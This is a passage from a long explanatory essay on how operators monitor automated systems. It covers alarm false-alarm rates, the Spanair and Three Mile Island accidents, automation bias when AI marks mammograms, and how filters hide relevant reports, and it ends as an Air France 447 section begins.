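An operator with ten dials spends half the time looking at them and has the other half for thinking, talking and acting. With twenty dials, the operator has no time for anything else. With thirty, even an operator who never pauses can look at each dial only once every 15 seconds, which is too seldom to follow its fastest movements. More effort or better training would help only if it made each look shorter. Collecting readings by voice is far slower. A round of 200 gauges takes 17 minutes, so the operator can follow only readings whose fastest swings take more than about 33 minutes.

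The observed behaviour fits the rule fairly well. In Senders's work with five participants and six dials, the number of glances at a dial and the time spent looking at it rose linearly with its bandwidth. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter (2018) repeated and extended the work with modern eye-tracking in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited*. *On Senders’s models of visual sampling behavior* calls the original findings "manifestly replicable".

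How people manage this is less clear. Senders assumed that people learn how fast each dial tends to move and plan their looks accordingly. *Expectancy or Salience?* tested this with a window that followed the participant's gaze and hid everything outside it. Without peripheral vision, people no longer divided their attention effectively among the dials. Some of what looks like planning must therefore be a response to movement seen in peripheral vision. An operator who gets readings over the radio, or opens them one at a time on a screen, doesn't have these cues.

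The 2W rule is also stricter than many jobs require. It sets how often an operator must look to reconstruct the whole movement of a pointer, but the operator usually only needs to know whether the pointer has crossed a limit. Senders had a version of his model for this, called conditional sampling, in which the timing of the next look depends on the last reading. The closer the pointer was to its limit, the sooner the operator looks again. This saves time as long as the pointer keeps moving at its usual speed. Under any of these models, an operator will rarely check a dial that has been steady for months, and may be slow to notice if it suddenly moves.

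### Level 2: what an alarm is worth

At Level 2 the operator still does the monitoring, but a computer also watches and raises an alarm in an emergency. The computer can keep checking without getting tired, but its alarms have a weakness because the emergencies they are meant to detect are rare.

Suppose a computer checks a system 100,000 times, and there is a real fault during one check in 1,000. The alarm is very good, with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%.

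| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| Silence | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are real, so the operator will find nothing wrong about ten times out of eleven. To make half of the alarms real, the designers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.1% without missing any more real problems.

A 9% chance of a fault is still ninety times the chance before the alarm sounded. If it takes a minute to investigate an alarm, the operator spends about eleven minutes for each real fault found, which is worthwhile when a fault could destroy the vehicle. But the FAA warns that users tend to ignore, mistrust or switch off alarms that are rarely true, and it recommends telling them in advance that false alarms are inevitable when faults are rare. An operator who knows that one alarm in eleven is real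 might expect the other ten instead of taking them as evidence that the system is broken.

The computer's silence is far more reliable than its alarm. Of the 98,902 times it stays silent in this example, it is wrong once. An operator who learns from experience will therefore learn, correctly on the statistics, to doubt the alarm and trust the silence.

Joachim Meyer and Yuval Bitan argued in their 2002 paper *Why Better Operators Receive Worse Warnings* that good operators get less from the same alarm. If a controller repairs half of the faults before the computer checks for them, about 50 faults remain in the 100,000 checks, while the number of false alarms hardly changes. The share of alarms that are real drops from 9% to under 5%. A low ratio of hits to false alarms may therefore be a sign of a good operator, so an engineer who measures it has to ask how many faults the operator dealt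 with first.

### Compliance and reliance

Meyer named the two ways of depending on an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is relaxing when it is silent. On his account, false alarms should weaken compliance by making the alarm less believable, and misses should weaken reliance by making the silence less believable.

Stephen Dixon and Christopher Wickens tested this in 2006 with a simulated uncrewed aircraft. Participants flew the aircraft from point to point, searched for targets on the ground and monitored its system gauges with the help of an imperfect alarm. When the alarm often sounded with nothing wrong, people became less ready to respond to it. When it missed faults, they watched the gauges themselves, which took attention from their other tasks. The two effects were roughly as separate as Meyer's distinction predicts.

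A second experiment, which Dixon and Wickens published with Jason McCarley in 2007, gave a more complicated result. Thirty-two students performed a tracking task while monitoring a system with an automated aid. Misses appeared to affect only reliance, but false alarms reduced both reliance and compliance and did more harm to overall performance. One plausible explanation is that people notice false alarms but may never learn about misses. After several false alarms, they may also trust the system less when no alarm sounds.

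The 2007 result suggests that false alarms take up more than a moment of the operator's time, because the operator goes back to checking everything and still has to answer the alarm. Designers often assume that a false alarm wastes only a moment, so they set alarms to catch as many faults as possible. The experiments used students, had far more frequent faults than most real systems, and penalized mistakes with nothing worse than a low score, so they are better evidence for the direction of these effects than for their size.

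Relying on an alarm is reasonable as long as it works. Suppose a person working alone catches 90% of a certain kind of error and an alarm catches 99%. If the two fail independently, one error in 1,000 gets past both. If the alarm makes the person so relaxed that they catch only 50%, one error in 200 gets through. That is five times as many as when the person stays alert, but still a twentieth as many as with no alarm.

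If the alarm fails without anyone noticing, an operator who relies on it misses half of the errors, compared with one in ten for someone who never had an alarm. The operator would be better off without the alarm only if it were broken more than about a fifth of the time, so a backup that nearly always works is worth having, even if people rely on it. The danger is that operators may not notice when it fails, because a broken alarm is as silent as a working one when there are no errors.

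### Spanair flight 5022

On 20 August 2008, a Spanair MD-82 stalled just after takeoff from Madrid-Barajas airport and crashed, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. The pilots had not extended the flaps and slats, the panels on the rear and front edges of the wings that add lift at low speed.

The division of work on the MD-82 was close to Level 2. The pilots had to set the flaps and slats and confirm their position with checklists. A take-off warning system was supposed to sound if they began the take-off run with the wings in the wrong configuration.

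As Lacagnina (2012) summarises the official findings, the crew had already taxied out once and returned to the ramp because a probe that measures air temperature showed an excessively high reading. They set off again after a delay of an hour and skipped important checklist items. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces the list that Spain's accident investigation commission, CIAIAC, made of the missed opportunities:

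- The crew did not move the flap and slat lever during the "After Start" checklist.
- They did not cross-check the lever and the indicator lights during the same checklist.
- They left out the check of flaps and slats during the "Taxi" checklist.
- Their last visual check, just before take-off, "was not a real check" of what the instruments showed.

After that, only the warning system could have stopped the take-off. It was there to back up four human actions, but it did not sound.

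The Aviation Safety Network quotes the commission's conclusion that the reason the take-off warning did not sound "could not be reliably established". CIAIAC's *Report A-032/2008* examines a possible cause, a relay called R2-5 that signals to several systems whether the aircraft is on the ground. The take-off warning works only on the ground, and the temperature probe's heater should work only in the air, so a faulty relay could have switched the heater on and the warning off at the same time. Mechanics at Madrid dealt with the hot probe by cutting the power to its heater, which removed the symptom before the aircraft left. If the relay was the cause, the crew had seen evidence of the fault without any indication that it also affected the warning.

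The aircraft type's history gave crews good reason to test the warning system. Almost exactly 21 years earlier, a Northwest Airlines MD-82 had crashed at Detroit after its crew failed to extend the flaps and slats. FlightGlobal reported after the Madrid accident that US investigators had found that the Detroit crew did not use the taxi checklist and that the warning did not activate. According to The Irish Times' *Spanair crash initial findings reveal wing flaps failed to deploy on take-off*, the manufacturer then advised airlines to check the flaps and the alarms before take-off, but the advice was not binding. Spanair told pilots to check before the first flight of the day and when crews changed. The crew that crashed at Madrid had done the check in Barcelona that morning, so the system could have failed at any time afterwards without their knowing.

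The accident shows how a backup can become essential without anyone deciding that it should. But these findings don't show that the pilots skipped their checks because they trusted the warning. The commission pointed to poor coordination between the pilots and interruptions in their preparations. Reliance in Meyer's sense is a change in behaviour, and we don't know how the same crew would have behaved in an aircraft without an alarm.

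The FAA's standard says that essential electronic components should test themselves when switched on and whenever the operator asks, and that automation that has run for a long time without incident should give some sign that it is still monitoring. Either would let the operator distinguish a failed alarm from one that has nothing to report. But that sign has to come from the part that might fail. In Madrid, a lamp showing that the warning system had electrical power could have stayed lit even if a relay was signaling to the system that the aircraft was in the air.

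### Level 3: everything on display

At Level 3 the computer fetches the readings, but the operator still has to look at them, and the operator's attention is still limited. In a 1978 experiment for the FAA, 26 men and 26 women each spent two hours watching a simulated radar screen like those the researchers expected in highly automated air traffic control. The screen always showed 16 targets, and ten times every half hour the letters or numbers on it changed in a way that participants had to report. Participants became significantly slower to notice these changes as the session went on.

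Computers can also gather much more than people can read. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence in ISR Operations* (Cook, 2021) describes this problem in military intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance. In 2008 a US advisory board acknowledged that there was more data than analysts could handle and that much of it was never reviewed. In 2014 the RAND Corporation estimated that analysts had access to as little as 5% of the total. The director of the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency calculated that, with existing methods, the agency would need eight million more analysts to analyze the video it expected to collect over the next 20 years.

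Cook takes these figures from other publications and uses them to argue for artificial intelligence, so they describe the problem at its worst. They still show that analysts can miss information at Level 3 even when nothing filters it. Analysts who can review only a small part of the footage may see whatever arrived first or came from the sensor they know best. Nobody chose those criteria for their relevance or wrote them down where an analyst could question them.

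### Three Mile Island

At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. The accident that followed severely damaged the reactor core. The October 1979 report of President Carter's commission, chaired by John Kemeny, describes in detail what the operators could and could not see.

The control room resembled Level 3. Instruments throughout the plant sent their readings to one huge panel, which displayed them without ranking, and the operators did the monitoring. The panel also had hundreds of alarms, but alarms draw attention to problems only when most of them stay unlit. More than 100 went off in the first few minutes, and the operators had no system for suppressing the unimportant ones. Reading 100 alarms at five seconds each would have taken one person more than eight minutes.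 Craig Faust, one of the operators, told the commission that he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel."

At Three Mile Island, a computer printer recorded the alarms, which should have let the operators work out what had gone wrong first. But the printer ran more than two and a half hours behind events and at one point jammed, so some of the information was lost. The FAA's current standard calls for a way to identify the first event in a series of alarms.

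The flood of alarms made it hard to find the right reading, and one important reading was misleading. When the pumps stopped, pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose and a relief valve opened to release it, as designed. The valve should have closed about 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open, and reactor coolant escaped through it for 2 hours and 22 minutes.

A light on the panel went out when the valve lost the electrical power that held it open, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. The light showed only the command sent to the valve, and nothing on the panel directly showed the valve's position. The command and the position match in normal operation, so the operators could have used the light for years without discovering the difference.

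A second indirect reading supported the mistake. The operators had no gauge for the water level in the reactor itself and judged it from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the cooling system. With the relief valve at the top of that tank stuck open, the tank's level rose while the reactor was losing water. The operators feared that the system was too full and cut back the emergency cooling water. More than a third of the coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes. The commission concluded that the accident would have been relatively insignificant if the emergency cooling had stayed on.

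The operators did have evidence that contradicted the light. The pipe that drained the relief valve reached a recorded 285 degrees Fahrenheit, and the plant's emergency procedure listed 200 degrees as the sign of an open valve. But a valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so the operators were used to high readings. The shift supervisor, William Zewe, also expected the pipe to stay hot for a while because he knew the valve had opened briefly. Both explanations were reasonable, but they led the operators to dismiss the one reading that could have corrected their understanding of the valve. Smith and Hancock's cycle of expectation and search fits this better than a simple failure to perceive, since the operators had seen the temperature.

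People who take a reading themselves know what they measured, but they lose that knowledge when they hand over the gathering of data, even if the computer or the wiring passes on everything it collects. Someone who has looked at a valve can report that it is open, but someone who has pressed the switch to close it knows only that they pressed the switch. A panel shows either fact as a light, so the operator has to remember or find out which one the light represents. The FAA's suggestion of giving users access to raw data would not solve this, because the light was already the raw data.

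The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required plants to install a direct indication of relief-valve position. Going back to Level 1 would not have worked, because nobody could stand beside a relief valve inside a reactor building during an accident, and a few people could not have collected the plant's other readings by hand. The requirement corrected only one light, and operators still needed to know, for each of the other lights on the panel, whether it showed the state of the equipment or only the command sent to it.

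## What happens to the items the computer does not highlight?

There is a strong case for highlighting at Level 4 because the flight controller finds the coloured readings for the pump and the battery faster than she would on a plain display, and the computer still shows her all the other readings.

Breast screening provides some of the best recent evidence on this question. AI systems now outline suspicious regions on a mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast, and score how likely each region is to be cancer, while the radiologist still sees the whole image. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues (2025) had 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, with and without such a system. The system improved accuracy, raising the chance that a radiologist would rate a random cancer case as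 more suspicious than a random healthy one from 93% to 97%. The hit rate rose from 81.7% to 87.2%, although chance could plausibly explain that difference. Reading took about 30 seconds either way.

An eye tracker recorded where the radiologists looked. On average, they looked at the region containing the cancer for 5.4 seconds with the AI and 4.4 seconds without it, and their gaze covered 9.5% of the breast with the AI and 11.1% without it. Gommers and colleagues conclude that the search became more efficient. But these averages include all the cancers, so they do not show whether the radiologists did worse on the ones the AI failed to mark.

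### How many looks a highlight saves

A simple illustrative model shows what an operator gains from a good highlight and loses from a bad one. The model is inspired by work that Donald Fisher and Kay Tan published in 1989, but it is not their own.

Suppose a screen shows N items, one of which is the target, and the operator looks at them one at a time until the target turns up. That takes (N + 1)/2 looks on average. Now the computer highlights k of the items, and v is the probability that the target is among them. The operator goes through the highlighted items first. If the target is there, finding it takes (k + 1)/2 looks on average. If it isn't, the operator has used up k looks and needs another (N − k + 1)/2 among the plain items. The expected number of looks is therefore

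v(k + 1)/2 + (1 − v)[k + (N − k + 1)/2],

which simplifies to [k + 1 + (1 − v)N]/2. With 20 items on the screen, a search without highlighting takes 10.5 looks. With four of the 20 highlighted, the model gives these results.

| Probability that the target is highlighted (v) | Average number of looks |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5 |
| 90% | 3.5 |
| 50% | 7.5 |
| 20% | 10.5 |
| 0% | 12.5 |

The break-even point is v = k/N, here 20%, which is how often the target would be highlighted if the computer picked four items at random. In this model, any rule that does better than random saves looks on average. Highlighting one more item adds half a look, which is more than offset if that item has more than a 1/N chance of being the target. *Minimizing the Time to Search Visual Displays* (Fisher, Coury and colleagues, 1989) addresses the practical version of this problem, which is how a program should choose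 the options to highlight in a long list to make the average search as short as possible.

If the computer highlights the wrong items and the operator keeps searching, the search takes 12.5 looks, only two more than with no highlighting. The greater danger is that the operator checks the four highlighted items, finds nothing and stops.

When targets are rare, operators are tempted to check only the highlighted items. Suppose one screen in 100 contains a target and the computer highlights 90% of the targets. Over 1,000 screens, an operator who checks only the highlighted items finds nine of the ten targets. To find the tenth, the operator would have to check 16 unhighlighted items on each of about 990 screens. That is nearly 16,000 items, which would take more than two hours at half a second each. Most people would reasonably skip that search unless a missed target could be serious, such as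 a leak in a propellant tank.

Experiments on speed have given less favourable results for highlighting than the model does. Tan and Fisher, in *Highlighting and Search Strategy Considerations in Computer-Generated Displays*, cited evidence that people can take longer to find a target with highlighting than without it, at least when the display has few options. According to Philipsen's *Half valid colour highlighting and visual search in menu options*, Tan and Fisher found in 1987 and 1989 that when the highlighting was right in only half of the searches, some kinds of highlighting made people slower, but colour did not.

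The model assumes that people always start with the highlighted items and need no time to tell them from the rest. The second assumption matters on a small display. With five items, one highlighted and a 50% chance that it is the target, highlighting saves three-quarters of a look on average, and a brief hesitation would cancel the gain. The advantage grows with the number of items, so a controller with 200 readings has more to gain than these early experiments suggest. Rudisill, O'Brien and colleagues described the displays used in the experiments as small and artificial in *Display Format and Highlighting Validity Effects on Search Performance*.

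### When the AI leaves a cancer unmarked

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) examined cancers that an AI had missed. Ten readers from the UK's national breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI system's marks. The researchers had chosen the cases to include many AI errors. The AI had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly flagged 14 of the 20 healthy cases.

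On the 14 missed cancers, the readers' median hit rate fell from 71% to 39%. They also made 0.44 fixations (steady looks at one spot) per second instead of 0.47, or about 13 looks instead of 14 over a 30-second reading. Pesapane, a breast radiologist, writes in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* that the eye-tracking explains the mechanism, because "the visual search itself contracted". But losing one look in 14 seems too small a change to explain why the hit rate nearly halved.

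*Discrimination of Radiologists' Experience Level Using Eye-Tracking Technology and Machine Learning* (2025) explains that a radiologist can overlook a tumour either by never examining the area or by examining it without recognising the disease. The small change in gaze suggests that some of Taib's readers did look at the tumour but dismissed it because they took the absence of an AI mark as evidence against disease.

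A radiologist can reasonably treat a missing AI mark as evidence that a spot is harmless. Suppose the radiologist thinks a faint spot has a 20% chance of being cancer, and the AI marks 90% of cancers and 10% of harmless spots. If the AI leaves this spot unmarked, the chance falls to less than 3%. Most spots dismissed on these grounds will be harmless, but the radiologist will miss the few that are cancers, so the hit rate for unmarked cancers falls. The calculation assumes that the AI and the radiologist make independent errors. A tumour that looks faint to a person may also be hard for the software to detect, and then the missing mark is much weaker evidence.

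The readers' hit rate may also have fallen simply because they had become more reluctant to call women back for tests. That would have lowered their false-alarm rate too, and on the healthy cases that the AI had wrongly flagged, that rate fell from 79% to 61%. No comparison group read the cases twice without AI, so the study can't show whether this happened. The AI's low scores may instead have reassured the readers. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one wrongly flagged case, a normal mammogram with three AI marks that scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100. Six of the ten readers marked something on it without AI, and only two did with AI. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) quotes Taib and colleagues, who found that the readers' gaze changed only in cases where the AI was wrong, which suggests that the AI affected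 how they read.

The study's choice of cases makes it hard to estimate the size of the effect in a clinic. When the AI in this study found nothing, it was wrong 14 times out of 20. In North American screening, only about 0.4% of women have the disease, according to the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe's commentary on the Gommers study, quoted in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). If an AI catches 90% of those cancers and falsely marks 10% of healthy women, only about one unmarked mammogram in 2,200 contains a cancer. Radiologists who work with such a system for years learn that an unmarked image is almost always healthy, and they may come to rely on the AI more than Taib's readers, who had little experience with AI. They would probably also miss more cancers without AI than the study suggests, because *The message matters* (2024) notes that people miss rare targets disproportionately often.

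### Gains on marked items, losses on unmarked ones

The overall benefit of highlighting depends on how often it is right. Suppose radiologists lose 32 percentage points on the cancers that an AI fails to mark, as in Taib's study. If the AI marks 90% of all cancers, a gain of less than four points on the marked cancers offsets the loss. If it marks only 65%, as it did in Taib's deliberately difficult set, the gain must be 17 points.

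Taib's result does not conflict with a study that appeared a week later, in which AI brought the cancer detection rate of general radiologists closer to that of specialists. Taib's 32 points come only from cancers that the AI missed, while a detection rate also includes those it marked. Pesapane treats the two results as pointing in opposite directions and attributes the difference to the human reader working with the AI.

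His historical example, computer-aided detection (CAD), is a better warning. This older software, which marked mammograms before the current AI systems, spread widely in the United States, but later studies of hundreds of thousands of women did not show the benefit its users had assumed.

An overall score can also hide a loss. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The researchers drew boxes on the images to imitate an AI that was right 80% of the time, and told the radiologists to expect that accuracy. All three found more of the correctly boxed lesions than they did without boxes, with the least experienced going from 63.5% to 85.4%.

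On 12 X-rays, the computer drew no box even though there was a lesion. One of the three radiologists found eight of these lesions when the computer's boxes were hidden throughout the test, but only two when they were shown. The other two did slightly better with the boxes, going from seven to eight and from five to seven. The radiologist who found fewer was also the fastest, taking about five seconds an image, and agreed with the boxes in 95% of cases. Yet this person's hit rate across all the images hardly changed, from 79.2% to 80.8%, and the false-alarm rate fell by half. A hospital that tracked only those overall rates would have concluded that the boxes were helping, and would not have noticed that this radiologist now missed most of the lesions without a box.

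In Matsumoto's study, the boxes did not narrow the search. On the correctly boxed images, the radiologists reached the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner, then read for 4.9 seconds longer and covered more of the lungs, the opposite of what Gommers and colleagues saw. *CTC CAD boosts readers' attention* (AuntMinnieEurope, 2015) describes an earlier study of colon CT scans in which marks likewise drew the eye to polyps sooner and made reading longer. Matsumoto's radiologists always saw the boxed images first, so some of the extra time may be due to the images being unfamiliar. Because Matsumoto's study had three readers and used simulated marks, it is best taken as a reason to report each reader's results separately.

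Pesapane advises radiologists to read the image before they look at the AI's output. This ensures they search the whole image, but they may still abandon their own findings after seeing the AI's. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which Pesapane and colleagues gave radiologists deliberately wrong AI results. When the radiologists saw the AI's result first, they followed it in 36.1% of cases. When they made their own reading first, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9%. Adding an explanation to the AI's output roughly halved both rates.

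### Attention narrowing

Researchers had seen similar losses outside medicine long before the current AI systems. In *Effects of Frame of Reference and Viewing Condition on Attentional Issues*, Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1998) tested cues for a soldier's helmet display. Sixteen people, half of them from the Army, searched for tanks, soldiers and land mines in hilly terrain projected on the walls of a room. An arrow pointed towards every tank and half of the mines. One trial in ten also included a nuclear device, always within 15 degrees of a tank or a soldier. The display never pointed to the device, but the device stood out from the terrain more than the other targets did, and the researchers told participants that reporting it took priority.

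The arrows made participants much faster at finding mines and no less accurate. But participants found the nuclear device in only 53% of trials when it was near a tank marked by an arrow, compared with 72% when it was near an unmarked soldier. The arrow had led them to the right part of the landscape, but they often missed the device, which was more important than the tank.

Rarity explains part of this, since participants missed 28% of the devices even without an arrow nearby. The task rules may have added to the arrow's effect, because participants could report only one object per trial. Anyone who followed the arrow and reported the tank had no further chance to find the device. The experiment therefore forced participants to stop searching early, which in the search model is the operator's choice. Many real jobs allow a second look, although an operator who has found one plausible answer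 may not take it.

In *When and why might a computer-aided detection (CAD) system interfere with visual search?*, Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012) recorded eye movements to see how such misses happen. Their 47 participants had no medical training and searched for a target in visual noise that resembled a medical image. For some of them, a simulated CAD system marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the other objects. When the marks showed where a target might be, participants did better overall than people who worked without marks, but they examined less of the image and missed more of the unmarked targets. In a second experiment, the marks were meant to help people identify an object instead of locating it. Participants again examined less of the image but did not miss significantly more unmarked targets, so the amount of an image people examine is apparently an imperfect guide to what they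 miss. The marks did not improve their performance in this experiment.

### Dimming on a naval display

A computer can also make the relevant items stand out by fading the rest. *Heuristic automation for decluttering tactical displays* (St. John, Smallman and colleagues, 2005) tested this with 27 experienced US Navy users in a simulated air defence task. The users monitored a crowded airspace and responded to serious threats. An algorithm continually rated how threatening each aircraft was and dimmed the symbols of the less threatening ones without removing them from the screen.

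Users responded to threatening aircraft about 25% faster with dimming than without it, and the dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they judged to be threats. Designers hope for this combination at Level 4. Users did not fully trust the algorithm and spot-checked its ratings.

Several differences from the mammogram studies may explain this. An aircraft stays on the screen and moves, so a user who overlooks it once can notice it later, whereas a radiologist usually finishes with an image in half a minute. The Navy users could also check the algorithm against an aircraft's speed, course and height, while a radiologist can check an AI's result for a patch of breast tissue only by examining the tissue again.

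### Is an ignored item any different from a hidden one?

If the computer had hidden the unmarked items in these experiments, people would have found them only by asking for them. The table shows how many of these items people found when they stayed visible.

| Study | Item without a mark | Found with no marks to distract | Found with marks elsewhere or expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taib and colleagues | Cancers the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
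| Matsumoto and colleagues, fastest reader | Lesions without a box | 8 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Matsumoto and colleagues, other two readers | Lesions without a box | 7 and 5 of 12 | 8 and 7 of 12 |
| Yeh and colleagues | Nuclear device near another target | 72% | 53% |

Highlighting therefore differs from filtering in practice. Even the reader who relied most on the boxes found two lesions that a filter would have hidden, and Taib's readers still caught more than half as many of the unmarked cancers as they had without AI. But the benefit of leaving everything visible varies greatly between people, so a designer cannot count on it for any particular operator.

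Operators also can't easily tell when they have lost that benefit. *Simple eye-movement feedback during visual search is not helpful* describes research in which people examined a scene for three seconds and then tried to mark where they had looked. Their answers were no more accurate than guesses. A radiologist who has skipped part of an image therefore doesn't know which part to go back to. A filter can make it more obvious than a highlight does that some items remain unseen. A folder labelled "173 messages" shows the flat buyer that they have messages left to read, while an operator with everything on one screen may believe they have seen it all.

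A visible reading is more useful to the flight controller the more chances she gets to notice it. Suppose the two coloured readings take up so much of her attention that she has only a 20% chance of noticing the falling tank pressure on each scan of the screen. If her scans are independent, she has an 89% chance of noticing it within ten. But if she always skips that corner of the screen because nothing there has ever lit up, more scans won't help, and the computer might as well have hidden the reading.

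## What happens when the computer leaves things out?

At Level 5 of the Observe scale, the computer displays only the items that pass its filter, so the operator sees less than the computer has gathered.

### The case for leaving things out

People lose track of a situation when they have too much to look at as well as too little. According to the FAA's design standard, crowded displays make visual search difficult. The standard also cites research in which people became worse at detecting a signal as irrelevant events came more quickly. Wickens, Kroft and Yeh (2000), in *Data Base Overlay in Electronic Map Design*, found that the time people took to answer questions about a map rose linearly with clutter. Pilots will even switch off a moving map they find too cluttered.

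Overload also affects where operators look. In *The Effects of Alarm Display, Processing, and Availability on Crew Performance*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, O'Hara, Brown and colleagues (2000) explain that operators do well to check unrelated instruments when a plant is running normally. Once something has gone wrong, they do better to check related instruments, which help them to recognise the fault. Overloaded operators may keep spreading their attention when they should be following up one problem. In one set of simulator experiments they review, crews detected 81% of the events early in a scenario but only 51% of those late in it.

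Highlighting reduces this problem, but an operator at Level 4 still has to search or scroll through everything to find the marked items, and the unmarked ones still draw some of her attention.

### One filter and 10,000 reports

Suppose an intelligence analyst receives 10,000 reports a day, of which ten are relevant to her work. Her filter has a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. On an average day it sorts the reports like this:

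| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed | 9.5 | 499.5 | 509 |
| Left out | 0.5 | 9,490.5 | 9,491 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

If she takes 30 seconds to skim a report, she can get through 960 in an eight-hour day. Without a filter, 960 reports picked at random would include about one of the ten relevant ones, and she would miss the other nine for lack of time. With the filter, she can skim all 509 displayed reports in a little over four hours. The filter hides an average of half a relevant report a day, so she sees nine or ten of them.

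Highlighting could give her nearly the same benefit if the program let her jump from one marked report to the next. After reading the 509 marked reports, she would have time for about 450 unmarked ones, but she would find a relevant report among those only about once in 42 days. The advantage of Level 5 over Level 4 therefore depends on how much the unmarked items get in the way. They need not do so in a list of reports, but on a map or a panel of alarms they take up space between the relevant items.

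At half a report a day, she loses about one relevant report every two days, or about ten over a month of 20 working days. If the filter's errors are independent, there is a 40% chance each day that it leaves out at least one of that day's ten relevant reports.

### Misses that nobody can count from the screen

The analyst can easily measure how much of her time the filter wastes. She marks each displayed report as relevant or irrelevant and finds that about one in 54 is relevant. To work out the miss rate, she would also need to know how many relevant reports there are among the 9,491 that she does not see. These three filters would give her practically the same screen:

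| Relevant reports received | Hit rate | Relevant reports displayed | Relevant reports left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 19 | 50% | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 95 | 10% | 9.5 | 85.5 |

Each of them also displays about 500 irrelevant reports. Experience doesn't help her tell them apart, because from a year of careful records she could accurately calculate the share of displayed reports that are relevant, but not the miss rate.

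She might not notice if a good filter suddenly became a bad one. If its hit rate fell from 95% to 50%, she would see about five relevant reports a day instead of nine or ten, but she could also see that few on a quiet day. If relevant reports arrive at random, at an average of ten a day, a filter that is working normally will display five or fewer on about one day in eleven. After a run of such days, she would know that something had changed, but not whether the filter had got worse or fewer relevant reports were arriving.

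People sometimes learn of a miss when a colleague forwards a report that the filter left out, or when an event occurs that a hidden report had predicted. These discoveries often come too late to be useful. They are also a poor sample of all misses, because people are more likely to hear about those that had serious consequences. To measure the miss rate directly, somebody has to look through the discarded reports, of which only about one in 19,000 is relevant.

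People who use a filter also tend to complain only about the irrelevant information it lets through. The analyst sees about 500 irrelevant reports every day and has good reason to ask for fewer, but she will rarely ask for the relevant reports that the filter removed, because she has never seen them. A developer who responds to users' requests may therefore keep making the filter stricter.

### A threshold set too high

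A filter can leave out relevant information because its threshold is too high, its criteria do not fit a new situation, it rejects valid data as faulty, or nobody switched on the feature that should have displayed the information. The operator does not see the information in any of these cases, but each cause needs a different fix.

Suppose the analyst's program scores every report for relevance and displays those above a threshold. Suppose also that the scores of relevant and irrelevant reports follow two normal curves of equal width, spaced to give the original hit and false-alarm rates. The next table shows what happens as the developer raises the threshold.

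| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | Reports displayed | Share of displayed reports that are relevant | Relevant reports left out per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 509 | 2% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 83% | 108 | 8% | 1.7 |
| 0.1% | 58% | 16 | 37% | 4.2 |

The strictest setting loses about eight times as many relevant reports as the original one. It still looks best to the analyst, because more than a third of the reports she sees are relevant and she can skim them all in eight minutes.

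A stricter threshold may still be the right choice. Moving from the first row to the second saves her about 400 reports, or more than three hours a day, and loses 1.2 more relevant reports. The change is probably worth making if a missed report means only that she learns of something a day later, but probably not if it could mean that she fails to warn somebody of an attack. She can judge the time saved from her own experience, but the screen doesn't show the figures she needs to judge the loss.

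Loosening an alarm's threshold causes more false alarms, which make operators less ready to respond to real ones. O'Hara and colleagues describe an alarm system and its operator as two monitors in a row, each with its own standard for what counts as a problem. The setting that catches the most faults when engineers test the alarm system alone may therefore catch fewer when an operator has to respond.

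### Criteria that do not fit a new situation

A filter with a sensible threshold can still fail because its designers had other circumstances in mind. This can happen with alarm processing in nuclear power stations. Low pressure calls for an alarm in normal operation, but the computer may suppress that alarm during startup, when operators expect low pressure. The computer may also display a cause and suppress its effect. When a pump stops, the computer displays "pump trip" and suppresses "low flow", because a stopped pump always reduces the flow.

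Now suppose that a pipe beyond the pump has broken as well. Both faults cause low flow, but the computer has identified only the stopped pump, so it suppresses the low-flow alarm as an effect of that fault. If the operator restarts the pump, the alarm appears, but by then she has pumped water into a broken pipe. The rule correctly links low flow to a stopped pump, but its designers did not provide for two faults at once.

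Designers cannot anticipate every disturbance, so some of the alarms they suppress may matter to an operator's decision. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission report gives this as a general objection to suppressing alarms. The usual tests of a filter are a weak safeguard, because people tend to pick test cases from situations they already know about. A hit rate of 95% on last year's reports does not show how the filter will perform on reports unlike them. Filters that learn their criteria from past examples have a similar weakness.

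An item that repeats what the operator already knows may still be useful. Serious faults are rare, so operators look for confirmation before they act on an alarm, and a second alarm with the same cause can provide it. In an earlier study that the report reviews, one operator objected when the computer suppressed the alarms that normally follow a reactor shutdown. Their content was predictable, but their timing helped the crew understand what was happening.

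### Valid data rejected as faulty: Air France 447

Sensors break, so many systems check readings before they use them. A nuclear plant's computer may compare readings from several sensors that measure the same thing and discard one that disagrees with the rest. This prevents false alarms, but it can remove a true reading that looks impossible because something very unusual is happening.

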